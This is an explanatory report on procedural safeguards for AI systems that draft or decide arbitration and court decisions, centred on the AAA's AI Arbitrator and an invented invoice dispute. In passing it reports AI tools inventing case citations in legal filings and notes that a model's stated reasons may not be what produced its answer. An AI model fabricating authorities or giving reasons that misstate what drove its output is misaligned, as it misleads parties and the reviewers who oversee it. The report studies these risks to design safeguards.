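# Procedural safeguards for AI decision-makers in arbitration and adjudication

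## Arbitration, court judgments and the part AI can play

Procedural safeguards are the rules about who may decide a legal dispute, what each side must be told beforehand, how each side can answer the other, and what a court can do if something goes wrong. Lawyers wrote nearly all of these rules for human judges and arbitrators. AI systems now summarise case files and draft decisions, and some developers and scholars propose letting them decide disputes alone. An AI adjudicator is any AI system that decides a dispute or drafts the decision, whether or not a human must approve the result.

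### Private arbitrators and public courts

In an invented dispute, a contractor refits a shop and sends a final invoice for 40,000 dollars. The owner refuses to pay, saying that the new floor is uneven. The contractor replies that the owner accepted the work in an email on the day of handover. Their contract sends any dispute to arbitration.

Arbitration is a private process in which the parties agree to let a neutral person, the arbitrator, decide between them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), US Supreme Court precedents likewise describe it as involving a written contract, consent and a private decision by a neutral third party. Parties often consent long before a dispute arises, as the contractor and the owner did when they signed. Parties can choose the arbitrator themselves or leave part of the choice to an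 institution. *A Human in the Loop* (Heep, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a leading US provider, lists candidates and appoints from the list according to the parties' rankings.

The arbitrator ends the case with an award, a binding decision that courts can enforce. If the award orders the owner to pay and the owner still refuses, the contractor can ask a court to collect the money. Gabriel and Latzel, in *AI-Assisted Arbitrators*, contrast this with mediation, where a third party helps the two sides settle but cannot impose a result. They see hardly any ground for objecting to AI in a mediation if both sides want it. An arbitrator's power also starts from the parties' agreement, but the state enforces the award and in return sets minimum requirements. These come from the law of the seat, the arbitration's legal home, whose courts supervise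 it. A hearing can take place in another city, or by video, without changing the seat.

A court at the seat can annul an award (called "setting aside", or "vacatur" in the US), but only on narrow grounds. The law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that under the Federal Arbitration Act, the main US arbitration statute, courts can vacate an award only if the arbitrators exceeded their powers, engaged in misconduct or showed bias, and generally cannot examine the arbitrators' reasoning. So if the arbitrator misreads the handover email and orders the owner to pay in full, the owner probably has to pay. Appeals on the merits are rare and usually require the parties' agreement or an unusually permissive law at the seat. Under the New York Convention, the treaty on enforcing foreign awards, a court in another country may also refuse to enforce an award if the tribunal or its procedure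 departed from what the parties agreed. Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration* connects this ground to arbitrators who let AI do their reasoning.

Without the arbitration clause, the contractor would sue in a public court, whose authority over the owner does not depend on the owner's agreement. A judge also has less freedom than an arbitrator. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, note that a judge may not decline to rule because the law is unclear or has a gap. Court decisions are usually open to the public, and the loser can usually appeal, sometimes only with permission. Linna and Linna hold that a legitimate legal system must let the public, and the parties through the appeal courts, scrutinise each step of a decision.

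Arbitration gives up much of that scrutiny for speed, privacy and finality. Heep and colleagues note that awards in international commercial arbitration often remain unpublished, appear only in heavily redacted form or contain no reasons. An AI adjudicator's mistakes may therefore never be found or corrected after the award, which makes the protections that operate before the award more important. Outsiders also cannot easily collect its awards and count the errors, so a public track record is slow to build.

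Due process is the minimum fairness a party can demand in either setting. It consists of notice, a chance to be heard and an impartial decision-maker. The owner must learn what the contractor claims, be able to submit photographs of the floor and answer the argument about the email, and have a decision-maker with no stake in who wins. Even with due process, a party can lose a case it should have won.

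### Four degrees of AI involvement

Gabriel and Latzel sort the uses of AI by how much control the system has relative to the arbitrator. AI may assist with parts of the drafting, generate a whole award for a human arbitrator to scrutinise and adopt, or issue the award alone. They propose adding a human appellate arbitrator to meet the objections to an AI that acts alone. Counting that hybrid separately gives four degrees: summarising the file, drafting a decision that a human reviews, deciding subject to human appeal, and deciding finally. As of late 2026, judges and arbitrators use AI for summaries, and drafting under human review is available and has been used in individual cases. Letting an AI system decide, with or without a human appeal, is still a proposal, apart from one commercial service that its developers announced in 2025.

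An AI system that only summarises reads the refit contract, the invoice, the emails and the photographs and returns a chronology and a list of the points in dispute. The arbitrator then decides and writes the award. According to Mondaq, tribunals already use AI to condense large case files, research the law and calculate timetables. The courts of England and Wales have piloted AI for summarising, building chronologies and analysing documents, as Rose (2026) reported in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*. Judges in California were testing an AI judicial assistant by June 2026. Mihalovich and Johnson (2026) warned litigants in *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* that they would not know whether it was reviewing their case.

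Gabriel and Latzel think such help has a negligible effect on the outcome, because the arbitrator still writes the decision on the merits. That seems right only if the arbitrator also reads the documents that matter. A chronology that leaves out the handover email could determine the outcome of the invoice dispute even though it contains no legal reasoning. The judiciary in England and Wales has guarded against this by requiring the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work.

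Drafting goes further, because the system writes the whole decision, such as an award of 34,000 dollars for the invoice less 6,000 for relaying part of the floor. A human reviewer must check the draft against the file and may change it before issuing it. The AAA has offered this since November 2025 through a product called the AI Arbitrator, which had issued no award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). Arbitrators have also used AI on their own initiative, and a Quebec court set aside one award for over-reliance on it, as Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reported.

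Public courts in England and Wales have set stricter limits. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) allows AI to support judicial decisions but not to replace them, and Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes a further rule that AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case". A judge who adopted a complete AI draft on the merits would have trouble reconciling that with this rule. Smaller contributions are easier to defend. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023, and explained that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable version of it. A human reviewer given a full draft award may be in a weaker position, because they may not have considered the question before reading the draft.

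Under the appealable model, nobody has to check the draft. The system's decision for 34,000 dollars binds the contractor and the owner unless one of them appeals to a human within a set time. Gabriel and Latzel's version uses an appellate arbitrator. In a speech that Hilborne (2026) reported in *Sales*, Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, suggested a version for public bodies, in which AI might act as a specialist first-instance decision-maker under review by a human court. He meant this for regulatory, planning and welfare decisions, and perhaps low-value civil claims, and thought serious criminal cases "a very different matter". Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales until autumn 2026, expected people to accept machine-enabled resolution of small disputes at first instance for economic reasons, as Legal Futures reported in *Vos*.

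The change from reviewed drafting to appealable decisions is larger than it looks because it shifts the burden of acting from the reviewer to the parties. A draft binds nobody until a reviewer acts, but an appeal protects only the party who brings it. Suppose the system wrongly deducted the 6,000 dollars and an appeal would cost the contractor 7,000. The contractor will probably accept the deduction, and nobody will record it as an error. The protection an appeal offers also depends on what the human may examine. A fresh hearing of the whole dispute can correct a misread email, but a review confined to points of law may not.

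At the far end, the system issues a final award without any human decision. The losing party can go to court only on the narrow grounds already described, so an error such as a misread email goes uncorrected. *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI Powered Arbitration Service* (Ambrogi, 2025) describes a planned service of this kind, Arbitrus.ai, whose developers foresee private automated systems handling a growing share of legal conflicts. The article was written before the service opened, so it is evidence of the developers' ambition, not of awards that losing parties have paid. *The Silicon Arbiter* (Evans, 2026) concludes that the Federal Arbitration Act, as it now reads, does not allow courts to enforce awards made without human involvement.

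### How a language model drafts a decision

Systems that draft decisions rely on language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or part of a word. The model starts from a prompt, which combines instructions with material about the case. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, the prompt contains the facts, arguments for each party written by another model, and a request to analyse how a US, English or Irish court should decide. The model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the draft and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A ten-page award takes several thousand such steps. Developers train the models further to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly, and many current systems work through intermediate reasoning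 or search a legal database before they draft.

The basic loop does not look up cases. Citations have a regular form (party names, a year, a court, a number), and a model can produce a well-formed one whether or not the case exists. Suppose the draft award in the invoice dispute states that an owner who accepts work by email cannot later complain of visible defects, and cites a case. The sentence would read just as smoothly if the case were invented, or if it were real but concerned the sale of a ship. In both situations the case would be a hallucinated authority, which is a case, statute or article that an AI system cites but that does not exist or does not say what the system claims.

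Courts have found many invented citations and quotations in lawyers' filings. Heep and colleagues report that in a claim for 89.4 million pounds in the High Court in London, the claimant's solicitor submitted 45 case citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. Many of the other cases did not contain the quotations attributed to them or did not support the argument. In April 2026 a US federal appeals court removed a lawyer from a case over briefs that were drafted with CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal research service Westlaw, and contained three quotations that appear in no legal authority. Giving a model the text of real cases leaves it less room to invent, but the American example suggests that even a purpose-built legal product needs checking. These incidents show that the error happens, but testing is needed to estimate how often it would happen in a well-designed adjudication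 system.

Accurate citations would not be enough. Linna and Linna argue that access to more law does little to help a model judge disputed facts, such as whether the shop floor was already uneven at handover. Their 2025 paper is a conceptual analysis that tested no system, and models have improved a great deal since, so it is more useful for identifying where errors may occur than for estimating how many a current model would make.

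### Protections for a system without a track record

Vos predicted in April 2026 that dedicated programs would decide many routine cases "as reliably as human judges", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Routine judicial decision-making “will be informed or directed by machines”*. He may well be right, but parties who sign an arbitration clause need to know how reliable a particular system is for a particular kind of dispute, and a new system has no record of real decisions. Until that record exists, which protections should apply at each degree of AI involvement, and what evidence would justify relaxing or tightening them?

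In a speech published by the UK Supreme Court, Briggs (2026) called for work on procedural rules for AI to begin in advance, rather than piecemeal as it did when the courts went digital. He also wanted lawyers to identify what the human elements of the process contribute to the rule of law before those elements erode. Linna and Linna would start by using AI in simple cases and extend it to complex ones as methods improve. Neither Briggs nor Linna and Linna specify when a protection can safely be removed. In the invoice dispute, someone would have to decide how many earlier awards must have been checked, by whom, and with what error rate, before a human could reasonably stop comparing the draft with the handover email.

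## How an AI-drafted arbitration runs from filing to award

The American Arbitration Association's (AAA) AI Arbitrator takes two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without hearing witnesses. The AAA's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), a set of slides from February, lists commercial cases as a later addition. The AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out the procedure, and the current version took effect on 18 February 2026. The dispute over the shop refit would qualify because it has two parties, concerns building work and can be decided from a contract, an invoice, some emails and photographs of a floor.

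### Filing and opting in

The contractor files on the AAA's online platform, giving a brief overview of the dispute, the sum claimed, contact details for both sides and a copy of the arbitration clause. The contractor also pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's administration and the human arbitrator's pay. A clause that merely names the AAA does not commit either party to the AI Arbitrator, so the contractor must state its agreement when it files.

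The owner has 10 business days from the filing to also agree and, if it wishes, send a brief response. If the owner refuses, the AAA moves the case to its ordinary process with a human arbitrator and refunds the contractor's $2,500. It gives no other refunds.

An owner might also not answer at all. Under the current Rules, the timetable for submissions starts only after the owner has agreed. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), in force from 3 November 2025, it started when the owner responded or when the deadline for responding passed. An owner who overlooked the notice could have had to argue over whether silence counted as opting in. The amendment removes most of that doubt, though whether the law accepts the agreement is a separate question.

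Once both sides have agreed to use the platform, neither can withdraw the case without the other's consent. They can withdraw it together, or the AAA can remove it if it is unsuitable. The parties can also agree to pause the case for 30 calendar days or longer while they negotiate. An owner who opts in without a lawyer and later reads about AI inventing legal authorities would therefore need the contractor's consent, or need the AAA to remove the case, to switch to an ordinary arbitration.

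According to the American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* of July 2026, the platform also does not offer binding arbitration in California and takes only claims for money. The owner could therefore ask for 6,000 dollars off the bill but not for an order that the contractor re-lay the floor.

Parties who distrust the system can agree at the start, under Rule R-13, that the award will be advisory. A human arbitrator still issues it, but neither side may cite it as evidence in another case, and no court can enter it as a judgment unless both sides agree. The contractor and the owner could use such an award as a basis for settling. It would be an expensive way to try the system, because the Rules list no lower fee for it and the contractor would still have nothing to enforce. The July release also fixed a fault that had made binding awards the default at filing, so users now have to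 choose the type of award themselves.

### Submissions and deadlines

The contractor makes the first submission, which can contain written argument, evidence and legal authority. The owner answers, and the contractor replies. The AI Arbitrator and the human arbitrator consider only what the parties include in these submissions. If the contractor attached the handover email to the original filing but does not select it again for the submission, neither arbitrator will consider it. A small contractor working alone could lose the case by missing this rule, which a lawyer would probably notice.

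If the owner opts in and then files nothing, the case continues based on the contractor's submission. If the contractor files no submission and there is no counterclaim, the AAA closes the case.

A counterclaim adds a stage. Suppose the owner wants 9,000 dollars from the contractor for sales lost while the shop was shut. The owner pays a further 2,500 dollars and, after the contractor replies, gets another 10 business days to answer the parts of the reply about the counterclaim. The November 2025 version had no such period, so the contractor had the last word on the owner's claim. Because the fee is flat, it is proportionally higher for smaller claims, at about 6% of the contractor's 40,000 dollars and 28% of the owner's 9,000. The award can shift these costs from one side to the other.

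The table shows the longest each stage can take without extensions. Business days exclude weekends and federal holidays.

| Stage | Business days | Total, no counterclaim | Total, with counterclaim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner agrees and responds | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Contractor's submission | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Owner's submission | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Contractor's reply | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Owner's reply on the counterclaim | 10 | – | 50 |
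| Feedback on the AI summaries | not fixed in the Rules | 40 + feedback | 50 + feedback |
| Award | 5 | 45 + feedback | 55 + feedback |

A case takes up to nine weeks plus the feedback stage, or up to eleven weeks plus that stage if there is a counterclaim. The Rules set no length for the feedback stage, even though the deadline for the award runs from its end. Parties deciding whether to opt in therefore cannot work out the date of the award from the Rules, though the platform shows them a due date once they reach the feedback stage. If the AAA allowed five business days for feedback, a case without a counterclaim would take up to ten weeks.

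Each party may request one extension of five business days for each submission period. If only the party due to submit requests one, extensions can add at most 15 business days to the simple case and 20 to the case with a counterclaim. Read literally, the rule would let both parties request an extension in the same period, which would double those limits. The AAA can extend a deadline further in exceptional circumstances.

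Parties can also shorten the process by filing early. Each 10-day period starts when the other side files, so a contractor who submits after two days brings later deadlines forward by eight days. Since the July release, the platform has adjusted deadlines automatically when a stage finishes early.

### From summaries to a draft award

Parties check the AI's work twice, according to the American Arbitration Association's product page *AI Arbitrator* as of December 2026. As each side uploads its material, the system summarises that side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the side confirms or edits the summary. After the submissions, the system summarises the whole case, including each side's position and the key issues, and adds a timeline. Both sides can comment, and the human arbitrator receives the comments.

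In the invoice dispute, the timeline might list "owner accepts the work" on the day of handover. The owner could comment that the email behind this entry only thanked the contractor for finishing on time. The effect of that comment depends on what the arbitrator does with it.

The parties do not see the next steps. The system summarises the key issues for the human arbitrator, who can edit the summaries. It then analyses each issue, the arbitrator can give feedback on the analysis, and the system drafts an award. According to one line on the product page, the parties get an "analysis" to validate or edit, but the more specific answer further down the page makes clear that they see neither the issue analyses nor the draft.

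The owner can correct a summary of the email but does not see the draft analysis, and so cannot object if it applies a case about the sale of a ship. Parties in an ordinary arbitration do not normally see a draft either, and showing it to them would invite a second round of argument over every paragraph. But withholding the draft means that only the human reviewer can catch a mistake in the legal analysis before the award becomes binding.

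The release notes also show how the software can fail at this point. Earlier versions let arbitrators move on to the sums of money before they had given the required feedback on the key issues. The award stage could use an unfinished issue analysis, and the assistant that answers arbitrators' questions about documents could return the same answer for different documents. The AAA fixed these faults in July, but three others that affect the file remained open: the case summary could fail to appear, the issue analysis could fail to appear, and the overview page could wrongly report that the claimant had filed no position statement. The AAA asked anyone who encountered these faults to contact it so it could confirm that the arbitrator had everything.

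The AAA publishes the new software's faults, which lets parties look out for them. The false notice that a statement is missing is a serious fault, because an arbitrator who believed it might decide the invoice dispute without reading the contractor's argument.

### The human arbitrator's appointment and powers

The AI Arbitrator selects the human arbitrator from the AAA's national roster. The parties don't receive a list of candidates to rank, although they would under the AAA's list method. The person selected must disclose any financial interest, relationship or other fact that might reasonably raise doubts about their impartiality.

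A party can object on grounds such as bias or a lack of diligence. The AAA then removes the arbitrator, and the AI Arbitrator selects a replacement. The Rules include no step in which the AAA first decides whether the objection is justified, and they do not limit the number of objections. This makes it easy to replace an arbitrator, but an owner who wants to put off paying can also use objections to delay the case.

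The system chooses the arbitrator who will review its draft, and the Rules do not specify how. Nothing suggests that it favors arbitrators who rarely change a draft, but a losing party could suspect that it does and would have no way to check. The AAA could easily remove the suspicion by publishing the selection criteria or drawing names at random from the qualified arbitrators.

Accounts differ on when the human arbitrator is appointed, and the Rules do not specify this. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* (March 2026) puts the appointment after the parties' feedback. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (May 2026) puts it before the system produces the case summary, and adds that the arbitrator confirms the structure of the legal analysis before the AI carries it out. The May account better matches the AAA's own description of the workflow. The timing matters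 because the award is due five business days after the feedback deadline, so an arbitrator appointed only then would have just those five days to read the file, check the issues and finish the award.

The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft. The draft may award damages and lawyers' fees and divide the costs, and it comes with what the Rules call "brief reasoning". The Rules do not require the arbitrator to expand that reasoning or record any changes. The contractor and the owner might therefore be unable to tell whether a final award of $34,000 was the system's figure or the arbitrator's own.

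After the arbitrator signs the award, either party has 10 business days to request a correction. The other party has 10 to respond, and the arbitrator then has 10 to decide. The arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. For example, the arbitrator can fix an award that subtracts 6,000 from 40,000 and gets 36,000, but cannot reopen a finding based on a misreading of the handover email.

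### Whether the AI makes a decision

The AAA describes the system's role in the outcome in two ways. Under Rule R-2(c), both parties consent to have the AI Arbitrator "make a preliminary decision in the case". The human arbitrator then reviews that decision, revises it as needed, validates and finalises it, and issues the award. The words "revising as needed" did not appear in the November 2025 version. On its product page, however, the AAA says that the tool "does not make case decisions on its own" and that a human arbitrator always decides the outcome.

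The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has come to place more emphasis on the human's role in its public answers about the service. In October 2025, *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* still referred to "every decision made by the AI arbitrator", although it explained that each one involved a human and that the draft was only a recommended award. AAA executives have spoken more freely about the AI's influence. In *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, Diana Didia, the chief technology officer, said that a summarising tool leaves the arbitrator's judgment alone, whereas the AI Arbitrator carries out substantive legal analysis and proposes outcomes, and the AAA intends it to influence the arbitrator's judgment. In *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, a podcast the AAA published in December 2025, the host suggested that AI "essentially"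 resolves these disputes. Bridget McCormack, who led the AAA when it launched the service, answered yes and added that a human stays in the loop throughout.

The two descriptions are compatible if they use "decide" in different senses. The AAA can fairly claim that the human decides in the legal sense, because only the human's signature turns a draft into a binding award. In practice, the system produces the first answer on who should win and how much they should get. The human has some say before that point, by editing the issues and responding to the analysis, but the wording of R-2(c) does not reflect this. R-2(c) is still the better guide for someone choosing whether to opt in, because the parties agree to that text and it discloses that a machine will produce the first answer. An owner who had read only the public answers might expect the arbitrator to reach a view independently and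 use AI to save time.

### How the AAA built the system

The AI Arbitrator is a set of agents, each a language model with instructions for one task, such as extracting the claims, summarising an exhibit or drafting the award. The AAA developed it with QuantumBlack, the AI division of the consultancy McKinsey. The system runs on OpenAI's models, according to The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), which TechYes' *Ai judges arbitration* (2026) reproduces.

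The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 of its construction awards, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026). It then refined the system with expert-labelled examples and feedback from construction lawyers and arbitrators. "Trained" can mean adjusting a model's internal settings on past awards, using the awards to write better instructions for an unchanged model, or letting the system search a fixed collection of documents and insert the relevant passages into the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation). Didia mentioned engineered prompts, defined collections and retrieval, but the AAA has not explained how much each contributes or exactly what it did with the 1,500 awards.

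The choice of awards affects what the system can learn. An award records how an arbitrator explained a result, but it may leave out evidence the arbitrator thought unimportant, and it does not show whether the result was right. If construction arbitrators have tended to treat a friendly handover email as acceptance of the work, a system that imitates them will probably do the same. The AAA presents this closeness to real arbitrators as a strength, and it does make decisions more predictable.

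Mondaq also notes that arbitration awards are generally confidential, and that the parties to the old cases may not have expected the AAA to use them this way. For new cases, the Rules provide that the AAA will keep everything about the arbitration confidential and that the AI's access to case data is limited and secure, but they do not expressly rule out using a finished case to improve the system.

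### Caseload and claimed savings

The service had many potential cases at its launch, but few parties chose to use it. Frank Rossi, the AAA's chief operating officer, said in the December 2025 podcast that the AAA handles thousands of construction cases a year, of which hundreds are documents-only. He also doubted that anybody wanted to be the first user. Quinn Emanuel attributed the lack of any award by March 2026 partly to the need for both sides to agree to use the service. As of December 2026, the product page lists industry prizes for the software but gives no number of cases or arbitral awards.

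The opt-in rule protects the parties but slows the collection of evidence about how the system performs in real disputes. If 300 documents-only construction cases qualified each year, and both sides opted in to one in ten, the AAA would have 30 awards a year to learn from.

On its product page, the AAA claims savings of 35 to 45% in cost and 20 to 25% in time for two-party, documents-only construction cases. It gave nearly the same figures in October 2025, before the service opened, and attributed them to "early testing". The savings are relative to its existing documents-only process. McCormack said in McKinsey's *Modernizing a 100-year-old business model with AI* that the AAA knows how long such cases take and roughly what they cost. The AAA has not published the number of test cases, how it chose them or whether the cost figure includes the parties' own lawyers. If that figure covers only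 the AAA's charges, the claimed savings imply that the $2,500 fee would replace one of about $3,850 to $4,550.

The time estimates are inconsistent. The 20 to 25% saving claimed on the product page would shorten a typical case, which usually takes 60 to 75 days, to 45 to 60 days. Akin Gump reports an AAA projection of 30 to 45 days, a saving of 40 to 50% if one compares the low ends of the ranges with each other and the high ends with each other. In the McKinsey interview, McCormack expected cases to finish at least twice as fast.

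The faster projection of 30 to 45 days looks optimistic, because the timetable in the Rules runs to nine weeks (63 calendar days), not counting any feedback stage, extension or holiday. If the contractor and the owner use all their time, the case will take about as long as an ordinary documents-only arbitration. Meeting the faster projection requires both sides to file early, and an owner who owes money has little reason to hurry. The AI can shorten the arbitrator's work at the end, but most of the allotted time is for the parties.

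## Why an AI adjudicator might face stricter procedure than a human one

If the contractor and the owner took their invoice dispute to a human arbitrator, their arbitration clause would be enough to start the case, and nobody else would have to approve the award. With the AI Arbitrator, both sides must opt in again, both can comment on the AI's summaries, and a human must sign the award. These steps add time and expense, so justifying them requires a reason that does not apply equally to a human arbitrator.

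### What is different about a new system

One obvious reason for stricter procedure is that hardly anyone has seen an AI system decide real disputes. A construction lawyer sitting as an arbitrator for the first time has no record of awards either, but the parties know a good deal about how such lawyers go wrong. They get tired, favour familiar arguments and overlook documents. A language model can fail in less familiar ways, such as writing a fluent argument about defective flooring that relies on an irrelevant shipping case. This reason weakens as people check more of the system's awards, but only for the kinds of dispute and the version of the system they have checked.

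A single system that decides many cases can also repeat the same error in all of them. Suppose 1,000 arbitrators decide one case each, each with an independent 5% chance of error. On average, 50 decisions will be wrong. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the total typically is from that average, is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7, so the total will usually fall between 36 and 64. Now suppose one AI system decides all 1,000 cases and has a 5% chance of containing a fault that makes every decision wrong. The average is still 50, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000, and the standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 218.

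Real decision-makers fall between these extremes. Human arbitrators share some faults because they have similar training, and few software faults would spoil every case. But even a weak correlation between errors matters. If 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always occur together, a correlation of 0.01 between any two cases raises the standard deviation from 7 to about 23, and 0.1 raises it to about 69.

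A shared fault can also hurt the same side every time. If the system treats any friendly handover email as acceptance of the work, and 100 of the 1,000 cases depend on such an email, 100 owners lose. Contractors who arbitrate often may notice the pattern and start asking for friendly emails. *Forced Robot Arbitration* (Horton, 2024) warns that companies that arbitrate repeatedly could learn how to win before an automated decision-maker. A track record helps with faults that have already appeared, but it is weaker evidence about one that a new standard contract or software update might trigger in every case at once. During early use, a cap on the number of cases between audits would at least limit how many cases such a fault affects.

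The system's reasoning is also hard to inspect. Eric Posner, a law professor who has run experiments comparing AI models with judges, said in April 2026 that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). A draft award might give as its reason that the owner accepted the floor by email, when the length of the contractor's submission had actually swayed the model, and nothing in the draft would reveal this. Reviewers who have compared many awards with the files may trust the results without trusting the explanations. A record of accurate awards is less useful to a losing owner, because a low average error rate does not show whether the system misread that owner's email.

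Human and AI adjudicators also differ in accountability. A human arbitrator who misreads the email can lose future appointments, whereas an AI adjudicator has no career to protect. This difference is limited, because US law generally shields arbitrators from lawsuits over their decisions, and confidentiality hides many of their mistakes from the people who might appoint them next. The institution that runs an AI system also has a reputation, and arguably more to lose than any single arbitrator. But the institution may blame the developer for a bad award, while the developer blames the way the institution used the software. A rule naming the person who answers for the award could solve that problem, though more successful cases would not.

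### Weighing a safeguard against its cost

US courts decide how much procedure is enough using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about a man whose disability benefits had stopped. A court weighs the private interest at stake against the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that an extra safeguard would require. It also considers the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure and how much the safeguard would probably reduce that risk.

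George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 he completed a questionnaire, and a state agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. The agency wrote to him explaining why it thought he had recovered, and he disputed one point in reply. His benefits then ended without an oral hearing. Two lower courts held that he should have had a hearing first, but the Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to two. In its opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the Court reasoned that disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so losing them is usually less dangerous than losing welfare. It added that the decision to end them normally depends on medical reports, which suit a written procedure, and that Eldridge could see the evidence and answer it. He could also have a full hearing later, with back pay if he won.

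Some invented figures show how the test might apply to AI, although courts do not treat it as a formula. Suppose a human check of each AI draft costs 150 dollars and catches two out of three errors. In the invoice dispute, the private interest is money, and an error about the floor leaves 6,000 dollars with the wrong party. If 5% of the drafts are wrong, the check prevents an average wrongful loss of 200 dollars per case (6,000 × 0.05 × 2/3), which is more than it costs. If a track record shows an error rate of 1%, the benefit falls to 40 dollars, which is less than the check costs.

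Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI adjudicator to decide whether claimants have recovered. A wrong decision stops payments of 1,500 dollars a month and takes a year to reverse. The same check prevents an average of 600 dollars in missed payments per case at a 5% error rate and 120 dollars at 1%, which is slightly less than the check costs. An agency with a million cases a year could save 150 million dollars by dropping it. But back pay will not recover a home that the claimant lost in the meantime, so a court could reasonably insist on the check even at the 1% error rate. It would have less reason to require an oral hearing before every cut-off, which would cost far more and might catch few extra errors if the dispute is about X-rays and test results.

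The test works less well for shared faults. In both versions of the 1,000 cases, each party faces a 5% risk of a wrong decision, so a court that looked only at this average would treat the two versions alike. To account for the danger of 1,000 simultaneous errors, the court would have to count it as part of the public interest.

*Mathews* does not apply to private arbitration. As Horton notes, US courts have repeatedly rejected due process challenges to awards on the ground that private arbitration involves no state action. An arbitral institution can still use the *Mathews* test as an analogy when it writes its rules, replacing the government's costs with the parties'. The analogy probably favours more protection before an award than Eldridge had before his benefits stopped, because he could still get a full hearing afterwards and the shop owner cannot.

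### Objections to a stricter standard

Extra procedure can make a small claim not worth bringing. Suppose the owner has already paid the invoice and wants 6,000 dollars back for the floor, with a 70% chance of winning. The claim is worth 4,200 dollars on average. If arbitration costs the owner 2,500 dollars, filing makes sense. If further safeguards raise the cost to 4,500 dollars, the owner does better to drop the claim and never benefits from them.

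Horton describes cost pressures on a much larger scale, which arise when thousands of workers or customers file separate claims against one company. Arbitration providers often require the company to deposit around 1,500 dollars for each claim. JAMS, a US provider, demanded 18 million dollars to handle more than 12,500 claims by Uber drivers. Horton expects companies and providers to turn to AI partly because it could decide thousands of claims individually without thousands of arbitrators. If a human had to spend two hours on each AI draft, 12,500 claims would take 25,000 hours, and much of the saving would disappear. Most of that saving would go to the company, though. Claimants might get quicker decisions but lose bargaining power, because high fees put pressure on companies to settle.

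Horton mainly argues that most objections to AI judges do not carry over to AI arbitrators. The US Constitution requires judges to take an oath and receive a salary, which assumes they are human, but it has no such rule for arbitrators. Unexplained court decisions give later courts nothing to follow and may violate due process. Arbitrators, by contrast, generally have no duty to give reasons, and their private awards rarely serve as precedents. Some arbitration providers require brief reasons in consumer and employment cases, but a company can override this with a line in its contract. Horton therefore thinks it would be "comical" to oppose AI arbitrators for issuing inscrutable awards.

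This is largely right as a description of US arbitration, so opacity alone cannot disqualify a machine. But that doesn't mean parties should accept opacity. Two businesses that pick an arbitrator they trust and ask for a decision without reasons have knowingly given up those reasons. A customer who accepted an arbitration clause in a phone contract probably has not, and Horton's article is mainly about such clauses.

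The article's technical material is also dated. Horton largely set language models aside and relied on older prediction programs, including one built from 600 Canadian tax judgments that classified workers as employees or contractors with over 90% accuracy. Horton did suggest that language models might remove any remaining worry about opacity because they can write reasons. But if Posner is right that the stated reasons may not be the real ones, some of that worry remains.

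Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, cites psychological research showing that people, too, often cannot report accurately what influenced their judgments. An official who refuses a disability claim may sincerely give a reason that played no part in the refusal. An institution that accepts such explanations from people needs a further reason to reject them from machines. The law professor Eugene Volokh, whom Horton quotes, makes a similar point about accuracy, arguing that an AI judge does not have to be perfect because the humans it would replace are not.

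This argument is a good response to anyone who demands perfection or complete transparency only from machines. It does not address the concern about shared faults, because a human arbitrator's bad habit affects only that arbitrator's cases. It also helps little while the AI system has no track record. A fair rule could set the same maximum error rate for human and AI adjudicators and still require more evidence that a new AI system meets it.

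### Correcting one system instead of thousands of people

Caputo goes further and argues that AI could make the decisions of US government agencies easier to supervise. Judges, legislators and the public struggle to follow the agencies' technical work, so courts and Congress began requiring records, written reasons and disclosure. Over the decades, these requirements have themselves become a burden. One agency took three years to change a single number in an air quality standard and had to process 700,000 comments. Caputo wants a "scrutable" state, whose decisions outsiders can understand well enough to check.

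Disability claims are a promising place to start, because officials apply fairly fixed criteria to very large numbers of people. An agency may have thousands of examiners, each with their own habits. If one examiner is biased, a successful appeal corrects one decision and may not change how that examiner handles the next claim. If a single AI system handles all the claims, auditors can run it on test cases, measure its errors for different groups and require a change that takes effect in every later case. A fault in a shared system does more damage because it recurs across many cases, but this also makes it easier to find. If a fault affects one case in ten, a random sample of 29 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one affected case, although auditors still have to recognise the error.

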